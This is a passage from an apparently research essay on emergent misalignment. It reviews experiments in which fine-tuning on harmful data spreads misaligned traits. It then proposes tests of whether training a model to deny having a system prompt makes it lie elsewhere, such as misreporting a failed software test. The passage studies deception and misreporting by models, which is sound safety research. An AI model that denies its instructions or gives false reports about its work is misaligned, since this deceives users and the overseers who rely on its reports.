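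This result, like that of Hao and Ho's training on statements about identity, shows that learning self-descriptions can change a model's choices. But as the researchers acknowledge, text from a misaligned model can carry traits to a closely related model even when its content seems unrelated to those traits. To show that the content mattered, they would need to compare training on the self-descriptions with training on the misaligned model's writing about neutral subjects.

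They also mixed self-descriptions into the harmful training data for GPT-4.1. With artistic preferences, the self-descriptions protected the model better than inoculation prompting or the same amount of ordinary chat data, and combining them with inoculation worked better still. They helped less with insecure code, which had not changed the model's stated identity. The researchers see this as evidence that such treatments work by repairing identity, but the evidence is limited to two kinds of data in one model.

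In a final experiment, they ran the harmful fine-tuning without Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. Misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. They infer that the effect of the training depends on the model having a well-defined character to damage. The models may instead have associated the bad behavior with the particular prompt used in training.

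### Testing the routes with a well-meant lie

Most of these experiments trained models on plainly harmful advice, which is stronger evidence about a character than a well-meant lie is. To study deception, researchers could return to the example of the private system prompt and train three copies of one model. The first would be trained to deny having a system prompt. The second would be trained to give the same denial, but only in response to prompts that openly asked it to play along. The third would be trained to say it can't share the prompt.

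All three would then face unrelated opportunities to deceive in new sessions, such as reporting on a software test that had failed. If the first copy lied more than the third, the cause would be the lie and not the secrecy. If it also lied more than the second, the framing would matter, as the character route predicts. Because the direct route can explain a framing effect too, the researchers would need three further tests on the first copy:

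| Test | Direct route | Character route | Statement route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the representation of the Assistant's honesty fixed during training | Lying still spreads | Spread stops | Lying still spreads if the self-description changes anyway |
| Prevent the model from writing about itself before it acts | Lying still spreads | Lying still spreads | Spread stops |
| Have the model write dialogue for other characters | They lie more too | Little change | Little change |

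The first test is the hardest because the researchers would need a signal specific to the Assistant's own lies. They would also have to confirm that the model still learned to deny having a system prompt, or they would repeat the problem with Nadaf's experiment. If several routes operated together, each intervention would reduce the spread without ending it.

Spread within one conversation requires no training. Researchers could place the same lie in the transcript as the Assistant's own free choice, as something the user ordered it to say, or as a quotation from someone else, and then give the model a new chance to lie. If only priming were involved, lying should increase by roughly the same amount in all three cases. A larger increase after the freely chosen lie would be closer to what Bem described in people, provided that equally small prompt changes unrelated to choice did not have the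 same effect.
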